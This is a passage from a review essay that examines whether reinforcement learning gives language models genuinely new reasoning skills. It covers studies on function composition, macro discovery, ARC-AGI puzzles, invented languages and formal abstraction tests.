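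Yue and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning. As evidence, they show that the base model assigned high probabilities to the tokens in the trained model's solutions, but they measured this on only two problems. A solution made of likely tokens can also be unlikely as a whole. If a solution has 1,000 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 99%, it will write that exact solution about once in 23,000 tries, although the chance of producing the same reasoning in any wording is higher.

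Imitating a stronger model had a different effect. A 7-billion-weight model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model no matter how many tries each was given, so a network of that size could learn more than the base model had. On the scale of novelty, learning from another model's solutions is at most acquisition.

### What training never samples

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own practice answers, so training can't reward an answer that the model never writes. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) states this as a theorem: if the base model gives a correct answer a probability of exactly zero, the trained model does too. But the paper also notes that a language model gives every possible next token some positive probability, so no text has a probability of exactly zero. Read literally, then, the theorem doesn't rule out any answer that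 a language model could write.

The practical limit is the number of samples. If one try in a million succeeds, 10,000 samples have only a 1% chance of containing anything to reinforce:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01.

A 50% chance of at least one success would take about 690,000 samples. At one success per hundred tries, by contrast, 10,000 samples would contain about 100 successes. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, compares several answers to the same problem and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. If every answer fails, none scores better than the rest, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

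Once a model starts to succeed, training can quickly raise its success rate. Wu and colleagues analyse an idealised form of training that multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. If that factor is nine, a success rate of 10% rises to 50%, and a rate of 50% rises to 90%. In this ideal case pass@*k* never falls, so a model can choose existing solutions more often without losing others. The losses that Yue and colleagues found therefore came from the way real training works.

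Training can also make a very rare success common by improving the individual steps. Suppose a solution has five steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.1. It gets all five right once in 100,000 tries, so rewarding only the complete solution would give almost no signal. But if easier problems reward each step separately, the model succeeds in one try out of ten, which is often enough to learn from. Once each step succeeds with probability 0.9, the model gets all five right in 59% of tries (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Training has only improved steps the model could already sometimes do, yet the model can now solve a problem it would almost never have solved before. The calculation assumes that the model knows which steps to take and in what order, which is the hard part of many problems. Still, it shows why the theorem in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* requires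 enough simple problems in the training mix.

### Training for longer

Supporters of reinforcement learning replied that researchers had mostly tested it on mathematics, on which the base models had already been trained heavily. In ProRL (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for an unusually long time while keeping its answers varied. They tested it on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, and reported gains even at large *k* on tasks where the base model did badly.

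Wu and colleagues later gave the ProRL model and its base model thousands of tries at such puzzles.

| Puzzle | Base, one try | ProRL, one try | Number of tries | Base, at least one right | ProRL, at least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a network of 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Planning how to move boxes | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| One-row versions of ARC puzzles | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
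| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
| Counting animals' legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

The box-moving result supports ProRL best, because the base model was still well behind after 16,384 tries. The base model could also solve most of the network-colouring puzzles, but so rarely that the skill looks entirely new when single tries are compared. On a separate set of 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge, the ProRL model solved 36 that its base model had missed, but missed 163 that its base model had solved.

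Some of those losses may not be losses of reasoning, because a model with a thousand tries can get some answers right by guessing. For example, a question about how two relatives are related has a one-word answer from a short list. Some of the gains may come from better formatting. The checking program often rejected the form of the base model's answers, whereas the ProRL model had learned the format by training on Reasoning Gym. Wu and colleagues corrected for the common cases, but they still list better formatting as a possible cause of the gains. They also suggest that training may have made half-reliable skills work together more often, as in the five-step calculation.

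### Learning to combine functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether a model can combine functions it has learned. They taught a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights 25 functions that change a string of letters, and gave the functions meaningless names such as "func_16". One function shortens each run of the same letter to one, and another reverses the string. Applying them in that order turns "balloon" into "balon" and then "nolab".

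The researchers first trained the model on each function separately. They then trained it on problems that applied two functions in a row, scoring its answers only as right or wrong and without defining the functions in the prompt. The test problems used functions left out of this second stage. For comparison, the researchers used the same scoring to train some copies of the model on single functions, and trained others to imitate their own correct answers to two-function problems (rejection fine-tuning).

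| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on two functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two functions | 64% | 27% |

Accuracy on problems with four functions also rose, from 1% to about 15%, although the model had never been trained on more than two. Extra tries narrowed the gap between the models on easy problems, as Yue and colleagues had found, but widened it on hard ones. With five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points at one try to about 25 at 1,024 tries. If training had only made the model better at picking solutions that the earlier model could also find, extra tries should have narrowed that lead.

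The skill carried over to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target (for example, 95 + 18 − 14 = 99). Practice on letter strings raised accuracy on three-number problems from 17% to 35% in a model that had already learned the basics of Countdown, but a model without those basics failed completely.

The model had probably seen one function's result fed into another during pretraining, because its pretraining data included program code. Before reinforcement learning, most of its mistakes on three-function problems came from ignoring the combination, for example by working out only one function. That mistake disappeared after training. Reinforcement learning may therefore have taught the model to use a familiar idea consistently. This is still recombination, since nobody had shown the model these functions together, but the experiment can't show that the idea of combining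 functions was new to it.

### Sudden success after long failure

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, chose problems for which the base model seemed to have no existing skills to build on. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes tasks based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for describing these factories and explained it in the prompt. In one family of tasks, the factory has to accept every robot whose tape contains a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

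A 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model solved none of these tasks in 128 tries each, and ordinary pass-or-fail training did not improve it. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with almost no fully correct programs. When they switched back to pass-or-fail scoring, its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then suddenly rose until it solved nearly every task.

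The number of tries makes this less surprising. Each training step used 768 tries, so 450 steps used about 346,000. Even if only one try in 10,000 succeeded, the model would have had about 35 successes to learn from, and each would have made later ones more likely. A score of zero in 128 tries on each of 100 test tasks is compatible with a success rate of up to about one in 4,300. The experiment doesn't show whether the base model could already solve these tasks extremely rarely or whether the partial credit led it to solutions it couldn't otherwise have reached.

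On a harder family of Manufactoria tasks, training with partial credit never produced a complete solution. Training first on related tasks worked only when those tasks needed similar methods. Other pattern-matching tasks prepared the model for the harder family, but tasks of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary digits did not.

Sun and colleagues argue that the game requires strategies unlike those of ordinary programming. However, a factory that searches for a colour pattern has to track how much of the pattern it has seen, and computer science textbooks describe machines that do this. The model had to learn an unfamiliar language from the prompt and work out how to express a solution in it, which was a considerable achievement for a small model but may not have involved a new underlying idea.

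DELTA also tests the three kinds of generalisation that its predecessor, *OMEGA*, took from Boden. After training on programs that simulate bouncing balls, the model scored 50–75% on slightly harder versions and below 10% on the hardest. It solved 60–70% of problems that combined two features it had practised separately, such as a moving container and gravity. It scored near zero on problems that required a qualitatively different approach, such as recognising that certain starting conditions make the ball's path repeat forever.

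Reinforcement learning also failed to produce new strategies on *OMEGA*'s mathematics problems, but there it also rarely helped models combine two skills, even when they had mastered both. Sun and colleagues offer the better explanation, which is that a programmer can often combine two features by putting both pieces of code into one program, while a mathematical problem may need a further idea to connect the two methods. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training never rewarded combining skills, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the bouncing-ball training didn't reward it either.

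### When researchers control the pretraining

In all these experiments, the base model had already learned from a corpus too large to search fully. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoids this problem by pretraining a small transformer entirely on an artificial language. The language's rules replace single letters with short strings, or the reverse. For example, if "ae" shortens to "c" and "bc" to "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a".

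The model was pretrained only on random chains of single-rule moves, in both directions. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right letter in at most 256 tokens. On the harder problems, even the shortest solution made of single-rule moves exceeded that limit, so the model needed shortcuts. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 tries each. After reinforcement learning on only easier problems, it could solve problems at those difficulty levels within 16 tries.

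Because the researchers knew every rule, they could check each move the model made. At first, training made the single-rule moves more reliable. After about 5,000 iterations, the model began to merge several moves into one, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". By about 12,500 iterations, it used these merged moves, or macros, more often than single-rule ones. By the end, most of the macros it used were ones it had found earlier in training.

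Rejection fine-tuning also produced shortcuts, but many of them broke the rules. A solution can reach the correct final letter through an invalid move, and a model that imitates the whole solution copies that move too. GRPO also trains on failed answers, so it discourages moves that appear more often in failures than in successes.

The shortcuts emerged only if the model had seen runs of several shortening moves in a row during pretraining. When the researchers kept the number of these moves the same but scattered them more, far fewer shortcuts emerged. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar general conclusion, that the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on both the base model's primitives and the practice problems.

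The 256-token limit makes the achievement look larger than it was, because the pretrained model might have solved some of the hard problems one rule at a time if it had been allowed to write more. Reinforcement learning gave it a shorter method, but the experiment doesn't show that the model needed this method to solve the problems. Still, a shorter method built from reusable units counts as an abstraction under the description-length account.

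Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 4-billion-weight Qwen3, using logic circuits with disguised gate names. After training, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four levels of increasing difficulty, within 16 tries. The model it was trained from rarely solved any of these in 1,024 tries. The trained model also simplified "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X, which training had never required. This works because "exclusive-or" of something with itself is always false. But the model may have known this identity from pretraining and recognised the disguised gates, so the experiment with the artificial language is cleaner evidence.

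### Why other experiments found nothing

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result. The models had to write programs that turn one coloured grid into another, using 119 basic operations. When they had learned only one-operation programs, reinforcement learning produced no two-operation ones. When they had first seen suitable two-operation examples, reinforcement learning raised their success rate by 2.1 percentage points at 64 tries and made no difference at 256 or more. It didn't help them write longer programs.

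The examples had to combine two operations that no single operation could replace. Flipping a grid horizontally and then vertically is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, so a model can learn that example without combining anything. With examples that needed two operations, a model with 8 billion weights succeeded 18.3% of the time, compared with 0.6% with examples that a single operation could replace.

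*Select and Improve* (2026) found a similar dependence in problems that chain together several pieces of arithmetic. Models already trained on two-part examples learned to solve problems with three to five parts through reinforcement learning, but models that could do each piece and had not been trained on any combinations didn't improve at all.

The sampling limit explains much of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve some two-function problems when practice began, so it had successes to learn from. Ma and Anand's models almost never wrote a correct two-operation program after learning single operations. In *Select and Improve*, the practice problems had at least three parts, so a model that had never combined anything had no easier problems to start with.

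The tasks also differ in whether the model has to work out which operations to use. Yuan and colleagues' prompts name the functions and give their order, so the model only has to carry them out. Ma and Anand's prompts show grids before and after, and the model must find the operations that connect them. With 119 operations there are 14,161 ordered pairs and about 1.7 million ordered triples, although many of these don't fit together. A model that has learned to carry out two named functions can add a third fairly easily, but learning to find pairs of operations helps much less with finding triples.

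These results also suggest training models on problems that combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while practice on separate skills may not teach a model to combine them. The combined tasks have to be easy enough for the model to solve some of them.

### The grade of novelty reached

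Recombination is the highest grade that several independent experiments support. Yuan and colleagues' trained model combined functions it had learned only one at a time, and DELTA's model combined simulation features it had practised separately. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* argues more generally that reinforcement learning improves performance on unfamiliar tasks by helping models combine familiar steps in new ways.

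Abdulsalam and colleagues' macros go slightly further. Neither the pretraining data nor the prompts contained them as reusable units, and the model found them, kept them and used them on later problems. They therefore count as inventions on the scale of novelty, but very small ones, because each only merges moves the model already knew. Under a stricter definition, where an invention must express something the old vocabulary couldn't, they would count as recombination.

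No model in these experiments did anything comparable to inventing zero to answer 3 − 3. The closest tests were the transformative problems in DELTA and *OMEGA*, and after training the models solved almost none of them. But the models were small by current standards, most of the training runs were short, and the training rewarded right answers. Systems such as RLAD and AbstRaL instead use reinforcement learning to train abstraction itself. The leading companies train much larger models with far more reinforcement learning, but outsiders can't inspect those models' pretraining data, so they can't tell which procedures were new.

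## Tests with fixed puzzles, altered tasks and invented languages

Researchers can test a trained model on a rule that is unlikely to have been in its training data, even without access to that data. They have used purpose-made puzzles, familiar tasks changed in one respect, and invented languages and formal systems. A high score still needs checking, because the model may already know a similar rule or may have used a different rule that gives the right answer.

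### How ARC puzzles work

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a collection of coloured-grid puzzles that Chollet published in 2019. A puzzle typically has three examples, and a grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colours for each cell (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). Every puzzle has its own rule, and the solver gets two attempts. The rules draw only on "core knowledge", such as ideas about objects, counting and simple geometry, which children usually have by the age of four.

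Language models normally receive the grids as text, with a digit for each colour. The puzzle below is simplified from one in ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles in the same format.

```
Example 1:   2 5 8        →   5
Example 2:   3 3 7 3 3    →   7
New case:    4 6 9        →   ?
```

The intended rule is "output the colour in the middle", so the answer is 6.

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps this format but has more complex rules. Chollet and colleagues report that two people who took the private ARC-AGI-1 test scored 97% and 98%. Between two and ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and at least two solved it. Every puzzle is therefore solvable by some people, but this doesn't show that a typical person would solve nearly all of them. On a somewhat easier public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, people averaged 64%.

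### From failure to scores above 90%

Language models did badly on these puzzles for several years. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) gives some reasons. A solver has only a few examples to learn from, and what counts as an object can depend on the rest of the grid. Mitchell (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, found that GPT-4 did much worse than people on ConceptARC. GPT-4V, which can read images, did even worse than the text version.

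Scores rose sharply with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) report in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that the 2024 ARC Prize contest offered $600,000 for a score above 85% on ARC-AGI-1, and that the best entry reached about 54%. Soon afterwards, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 was tested on a different hidden set and scored 76% with little reasoning and 88% with a lot.

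ARC-AGI-2 brought scores down again, but only for about a year. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) lists scores between 31% and 54% for the leading models of December 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had passed 90% on both versions of the test, according to *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (Alberto). Claude Opus 5 matched the best earlier results with 97.5% and 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

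| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Best contest entry | about 54% | – |
| December 2024 | o3 (pre-release, high effort) | 88% | – |
| November 2025 | Best contest entry | – | 24% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 54% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% |
| December 2026 | Best contest entry | – | 91.25% |

The latest contest result is the hardest to explain by leaked answers, because contest entries run offline on a fully private set. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the contest, tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, which it has to send to the companies' computers. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on the fully private set in the results released on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen won the contest and the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline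 Puzzle Test* (2026). ARC Prize has moved on to ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to discover the rules of a game by playing it.

### Practice on related puzzles

Chollet and colleagues warned in January 2026 that reasoning models' success depends on their knowledge of the domain, including on ARC-AGI-2. In their view, a model can reliably do a task if its pretraining covered the subject well and its answers can be checked. They argue that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way.

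Chollet and colleagues also found signs of contamination. They gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of digits without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model nevertheless called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those digits. Its training data evidently included a good deal of ARC material. A private test set prevents a model from memorising the answers, but practice on similar public puzzles can still help, as it did in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment. Chollet and colleagues could not tell how much exposure to ARC material had raised scores or whether any company had deliberately trained on it.

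Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a small network, with 75 million weights, trained only on ARC data, including altered copies of the training puzzles. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, the same score as o3 at low effort, though on a different set. A good score on ARC-AGI-1 therefore doesn't require broad reasoning ability. The network solved about 17% of the puzzles on ARC-AGI-2, which seems harder to master by training on ARC puzzles alone, at least for a network of this size.

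To test how much models depend on the usual format, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "#" and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's score at medium effort fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They conclude that the model had overfitted to the digits, meaning it had learned habits that work only in the format it was trained on.

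That may be right, but text made of such symbols might be harder for a model to process even if it had never seen ARC. A useful test would keep the digits but shuffle which colour each one stands for. Even with the symbols, GPT-5.2 kept more than four fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so most of its ability did not depend on the digits.

Chollet and colleagues also draw too sharp a contrast with people. People rely on core knowledge, and someone with no concept of symmetry would struggle with a puzzle about reflections. It is more useful to ask how far a solver can go beyond what it already knows. ARC is meant to test acquisition, since its examples supply a rule the solver hasn't seen. But if a model has practised on thousands of similar puzzles, a right answer may show only transfer or recombination.

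### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all 480 ConceptARC puzzles, which cover 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They had the models state a rule in words along with each answer, to find out which rules the models use. They classed each rule as intended, unintended (it fits the examples but relies on a pattern other than the intended one) or incorrect.

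In the original version of the middle-colour puzzle, Claude's rule was to find the colours that occur least often, sort them by number and output the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. This rule also works on the simplified version above, because each number in 4 6 9 occurs once and the second smallest is 6. But if the new case were 9 2 4, the rule would give 4, while the colour in the middle is 2. It would fail because it orders the digits by size, although they are only labels for colours.

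A model can also find an unintended rule that fits every example but gives the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to remove the two smallest shapes, using the colour numbers to break ties.

The researchers also repeated the test with images of the grids. The results below are for models that could run Python programs.

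| Model | Text: right answers | Text: right answers with an unintended or incorrect rule | Images: right answers | Images: intended rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | about 27% | 29% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | about 27% | 6% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | about 19% | 7% | 14% |

People, who saw only images, got 73% of the puzzles right, and about 7% of their right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. So when the models were given the puzzles as text, their accuracy made them look more humanlike than they were. With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the grid's size, so their poor scores partly reflected difficulty perceiving the images.

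These figures may overstate the difference between people and the models. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points. People also saw no digits, so they couldn't have used Claude's shortcut. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would take such shortcuts with the text version.

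A model may not have used the rule it stated, but its answer grid matched that rule in more than 90% of the cases the researchers examined. Each model also attempted 48 of the puzzles three times, and its three rules for a puzzle fell into the same class in only a little over half of the cases. A model that takes a shortcut on one attempt may use the intended abstraction on the next, so a single shortcut is weak evidence that the model lacks that abstraction.

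Claude's rule about the rarest colours is itself an abstraction, since it covers many grids, but it stops working when someone changes the labels. Giving each puzzle ten test grids, as Mondorf and colleagues do, would expose many rules of this sort. Beger and colleagues did not examine the rules of newer models, and we can't tell from a high ARC score how often those models still use shortcuts that happen to give the right answer.

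### Changed alphabets and number bases

Researchers can also change one convention of a task that models do well. Letter-string analogies, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised in the 1980s, are well suited to this. Told that "a b c" becomes "a b d" and asked what "i j k" becomes, most people say "i j l". As Beger and colleagues recount, Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3 matched people on such problems. Hodel and West, and later Lewis and Mitchell, found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on variations that people handled without trouble.

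One variation uses a shuffled alphabet in which, for example, *d* and *m* trade places, so that *m* follows *c* and *d* follows *l*. If "a b c" becomes "a b m", then "j k l" should become "j k d". A model that still uses the ordinary alphabet will answer "j k m".

In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues made a similar change to arithmetic by asking language models to add in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63, because 7 and 5 make twelve, which is one nine to carry and three left over. GPT-4 and other models of the time did much worse at this than at ordinary addition.

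In 2024, Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to work out each letter's place in an unfamiliar list. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs solved these problems much better. This is a good answer to the claim that the model had no grasp of analogy, but it also means that without a program the model could not reliably apply a familiar idea, "the next letter", to a new ordering.

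These altered tasks measure transfer, since the model already has the rule and only the material changes. Newer models handle some of these changes very well, as GPT-5 did with random strings in Dong and colleagues' test of syllogisms. But GPT-5.2 lost accuracy when symbols replaced ARC's digits, so unfamiliar material can still cause mistakes.

### Languages described only in the prompt

Tests with invented languages can require more than adapting to a changed convention. Zimmerman and colleagues described their languages in words and gave no example sentences, so the models had nothing to copy. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama base model, and Qwen both with and without a chain of thought, and collected 50 outputs from each for every set of rules.

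One experiment was designed to rule out simple echoing. The models wrote a story under three conditions:

- an ordinary English story;
- an ordinary English story, after a prompt that listed rare letter pairs;
- a story in a new language whose building blocks were those same letter pairs.

If models only repeated what was in the prompt, the last two conditions would give similar results. For GPT-4o, the median share of rare letter pairs in the story was zero in the first condition, 0.2% in the second and 57% in the third. Only the Llama base model showed no reliable difference between the last two conditions.

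In another experiment, models were told to add an irrelevant verb, marked with the ending "-qw", after each main verb. When they were also told that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning, every model chose less closely related verbs. This differs from ordinary text, where neighbouring verbs are usually related.

Translation between two invented systems was the hardest task. In one version, "-qw" marks the past tense in the first system and the future in the second, while "-jx" marks the present in the first and the past in the second. A model that copies the endings gets the tenses wrong. This version combined about 15 such requirements, and every model's output was closer to the answer key than random strings were.

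The other version had about 17 requirements, and its answers consisted mostly of numbers and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen with a chain of thought had a median similarity score of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o was next best at 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored zero. Qwen did far worse without a chain of thought, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in carrying out many steps at once.

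Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large public training collections for 19 phrases characteristic of these languages. They found only one, in a few unrelated passages. The search covered OLMo's training data but not that of Qwen, which produced the best translations. Direct recall still seems unlikely, given how odd the rules are.

The study provides good evidence against the claim that language models only reproduce surface patterns. It is weaker evidence that they can learn new concepts, because the descriptions rely on familiar ideas such as tense and kinship. The models learned a set of rules from a description, though a sceptic could call this a recombination of familiar ideas.

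A description alone was not enough for the small Qwen3 model in Sun and colleagues' study, which also needed practice before it could solve tasks in the factory-building language.

Researchers have also tried this with a real language, Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers in western New Guinea and almost no presence online. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave models material from a Kalamang grammar book, and the models translated less well than a person who had learned from the same book. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, translated about as well as that person. Seth Aycock and colleagues then found that almost all of the benefit came from the book's translated example sentences rather than its explanations of grammar.

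### A formal test of the "jump"

Zahavy's claim that language models can't make the jump to new scientific premises has been hard to test, partly because nobody had defined such a jump precisely. Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato propose a definition for part of the jump in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026). In their test, a model receives an incomplete mathematical structure and a set of requirements that rule out the obvious way to complete it. The model has to abandon that default and find the one structure that meets the requirements.

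The smallest instance has one input, one output and an unknown set of hidden states between them. A switch can rearrange the hidden states, but it must leave the one that the input leads to in place, and using it twice must put everything back. The simplest completion has a single hidden state and a switch that does nothing.

Shi and colleagues then require that the switch change something and that there be at most three hidden states. The state that the input reaches can't move, so the switch needs at least two other states to swap. With a limit of three, the only solution is one fixed state and two that trade places. The original data gave no evidence of the two extra states. If states with different names count as different, 3 of the 25 possible completions with up to four states are correct, so a random guess succeeds 12% of the time.

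In larger problems, the defaults come from category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them. Its "Kan extensions" are two standard ways of completing partial data. For example, if three inputs lead to two outputs through an unknown set, one extension makes that set a copy of the inputs and the other a copy of the outputs.

Shi and colleagues checked whether these really were the models' defaults. They gave each model the same problem in three forms:

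1. Without the extra requirements, to see what the model produces by default.
2. With requirements that exclude the default.
3. With requirements that select the default, to check that the model can do the task at all.

The study tested 14 models on 259 instances, each mathematically guaranteed to have only one correct structure, apart from the names of its parts. GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together gave the default in 106 of 108 answers when nothing excluded it, and the correct structure in 159 of 162 answers when the requirements excluded the default. They also passed all 54 checks of the third form.

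All the models together gave the excluded default only once in 13,300 answers. This is little evidence of success by itself, because a model can abandon the default and still be wrong. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which answered without a chain of thought, broke a requirement in 2,385 of 2,416 answers. Most failures by open models that did write out their reasoning came from hitting the token limit. When Shi and colleagues raised the limit for four of them from 12,000 to 18,000 tokens, their correct answers rose from 177 to 353 out of 432.

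The problems are also easier than the odds of guessing suggest. In the largest instances, a random guess would succeed less than once in a billion tries, but someone who understands the requirements can work out the structure directly, as in the small example. A program needed at most 2.1 seconds for the six instances that the researchers checked by listing every possibility.

Shi and colleagues supplied the requirements because without them many completions would be equally acceptable, and the test couldn't be graded. A scientist making a real discovery has to find the requirements, often by noticing that something doesn't fit, and may also have to invent the kind of mathematical object that could satisfy them. Einstein, for example, had to find for himself the requirement that gravity and acceleration be locally equivalent. Zahavy had already granted that a model could plausibly derive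 general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, so the models' success doesn't refute him, but it does count against a broader claim that models can't abandon a familiar answer when the evidence rules it out. On the scale of novelty, the test measures recombination, since sets, maps and swaps are all standard mathematics.

Shi and colleagues also describe a harder test they have not yet run. If the smallest problem allowed four hidden states instead of three, two structures would be acceptable, because the fourth state could stay fixed. A later observation could show that only one state stays fixed, and a model that had chosen the four-state structure would have to change it. This would test more directly whether models can revise an abstraction after they have begun to use it.

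### Noticing a change without finding its cause

For the Elenchos test in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) start with a formal system such as the lambda calculus, a tiny language for defining and applying functions. They may then secretly change one or more of its rules. The model has to decide whether the system has changed and, if so, work out the new rules from how the system behaves.

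Subtraction can illustrate the difference between these two tasks. Suppose a calculator gives 9 for 10 − 4 − 3 instead of 3. The error is easy to see, but at least two changes would explain it. The calculator might work from right to left, as in 10 − (4 − 3), or it might treat every minus sign after the first as a plus. A longer calculation would show which rule it uses, because 10 − 4 − 3 − 2 comes to 7 under the first rule and 11 under the second.

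Steiglechner and colleagues found that models often noticed a change but struggled to identify what it was. When several changes interacted, the models frequently found only some of them. Giving the models more room to reason helped only a little, a result the researchers call preliminary. Elenchos measures acquisition, since the model has to learn an unfamiliar rule from its effects. But the rule modifies a known one, so success would not require a wholly new concept.

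Most earlier studies also found that models were worse than people at abduction, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). In that paper's task, people and models choose between two explanations of how a story got from its beginning to its end. This tests whether they can recognise a good explanation, whereas Elenchos requires them to come up with one.

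Models may therefore be better at meeting a stated requirement, as in Shi and colleagues' test, than at working out an unstated rule. A direct comparison would need to test the same models on similar problems of both kinds. The scores above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 show that models can often infer unstated rules. But ARC's designers choose their examples so that a person can find the rule, whereas interacting changes to a formal system can leave much less obvious clues.

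## Tests where the rules must be discovered by acting

People often have to learn a rule by producing their own examples, for example by pressing a button and seeing what happens. In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games that test this ability. The player gets no instructions or stated goal and has to work out from the game's responses what the controls do and what counts as winning.

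### How the games work

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 rows and 64 columns in up to 16 colours. Each turn, the player presses one of five keys, clicks a cell or uses undo. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. The games draw on core knowledge, including simple physics and the idea that some objects pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures.

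In the game "ar25", two shapes mirror each other, so when one moves three columns left, the other moves three columns right. If the mirror line is at column 31, a shape at column 20 has its image at column 42. On the next level, the mirror line can move too. Other games also get harder by combining mechanics. *Schema* (2026), a study of AI agents that explore unknown environments by writing programs, counts 183 levels in the 25 public games.

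ARC Prize keeps the other 110 games private, using 55 to test commercial models and 55 for its contest. These games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics.

The designers also checked that the games differed from one another, using a test much like comparing description lengths. If each of two games needed a 100-line program to solve it, and a single 100-line program could solve both, they considered the games too similar. This test is lenient, since a pair would pass if the joint program had 140 lines, even though the two solutions would share 60 of them. It excludes near-copies, but a model could still reuse a lot from one game in another.

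Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. It had used a similar standard for ARC-AGI-2.

### Counting actions

For each level that an AI completes, the basic score is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)².

If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores (10 ÷ 100)² = 1%. Squaring the ratio penalizes undirected trial and error more heavily. In a 2025 trial with three hidden games, the best entry scored 12.58% with a small network that learned which actions would change the screen.

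When ARC-AGI-3 launched, its human baseline came from the second-best of ten first-time players, and a level score could not exceed 1, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April, ARC Prize changed the baseline to roughly the median player among those who completed the level and raised the limit to 1.15. An AI can now make up for a slow level with a fast one, but its score for a whole game still can't exceed 100%.

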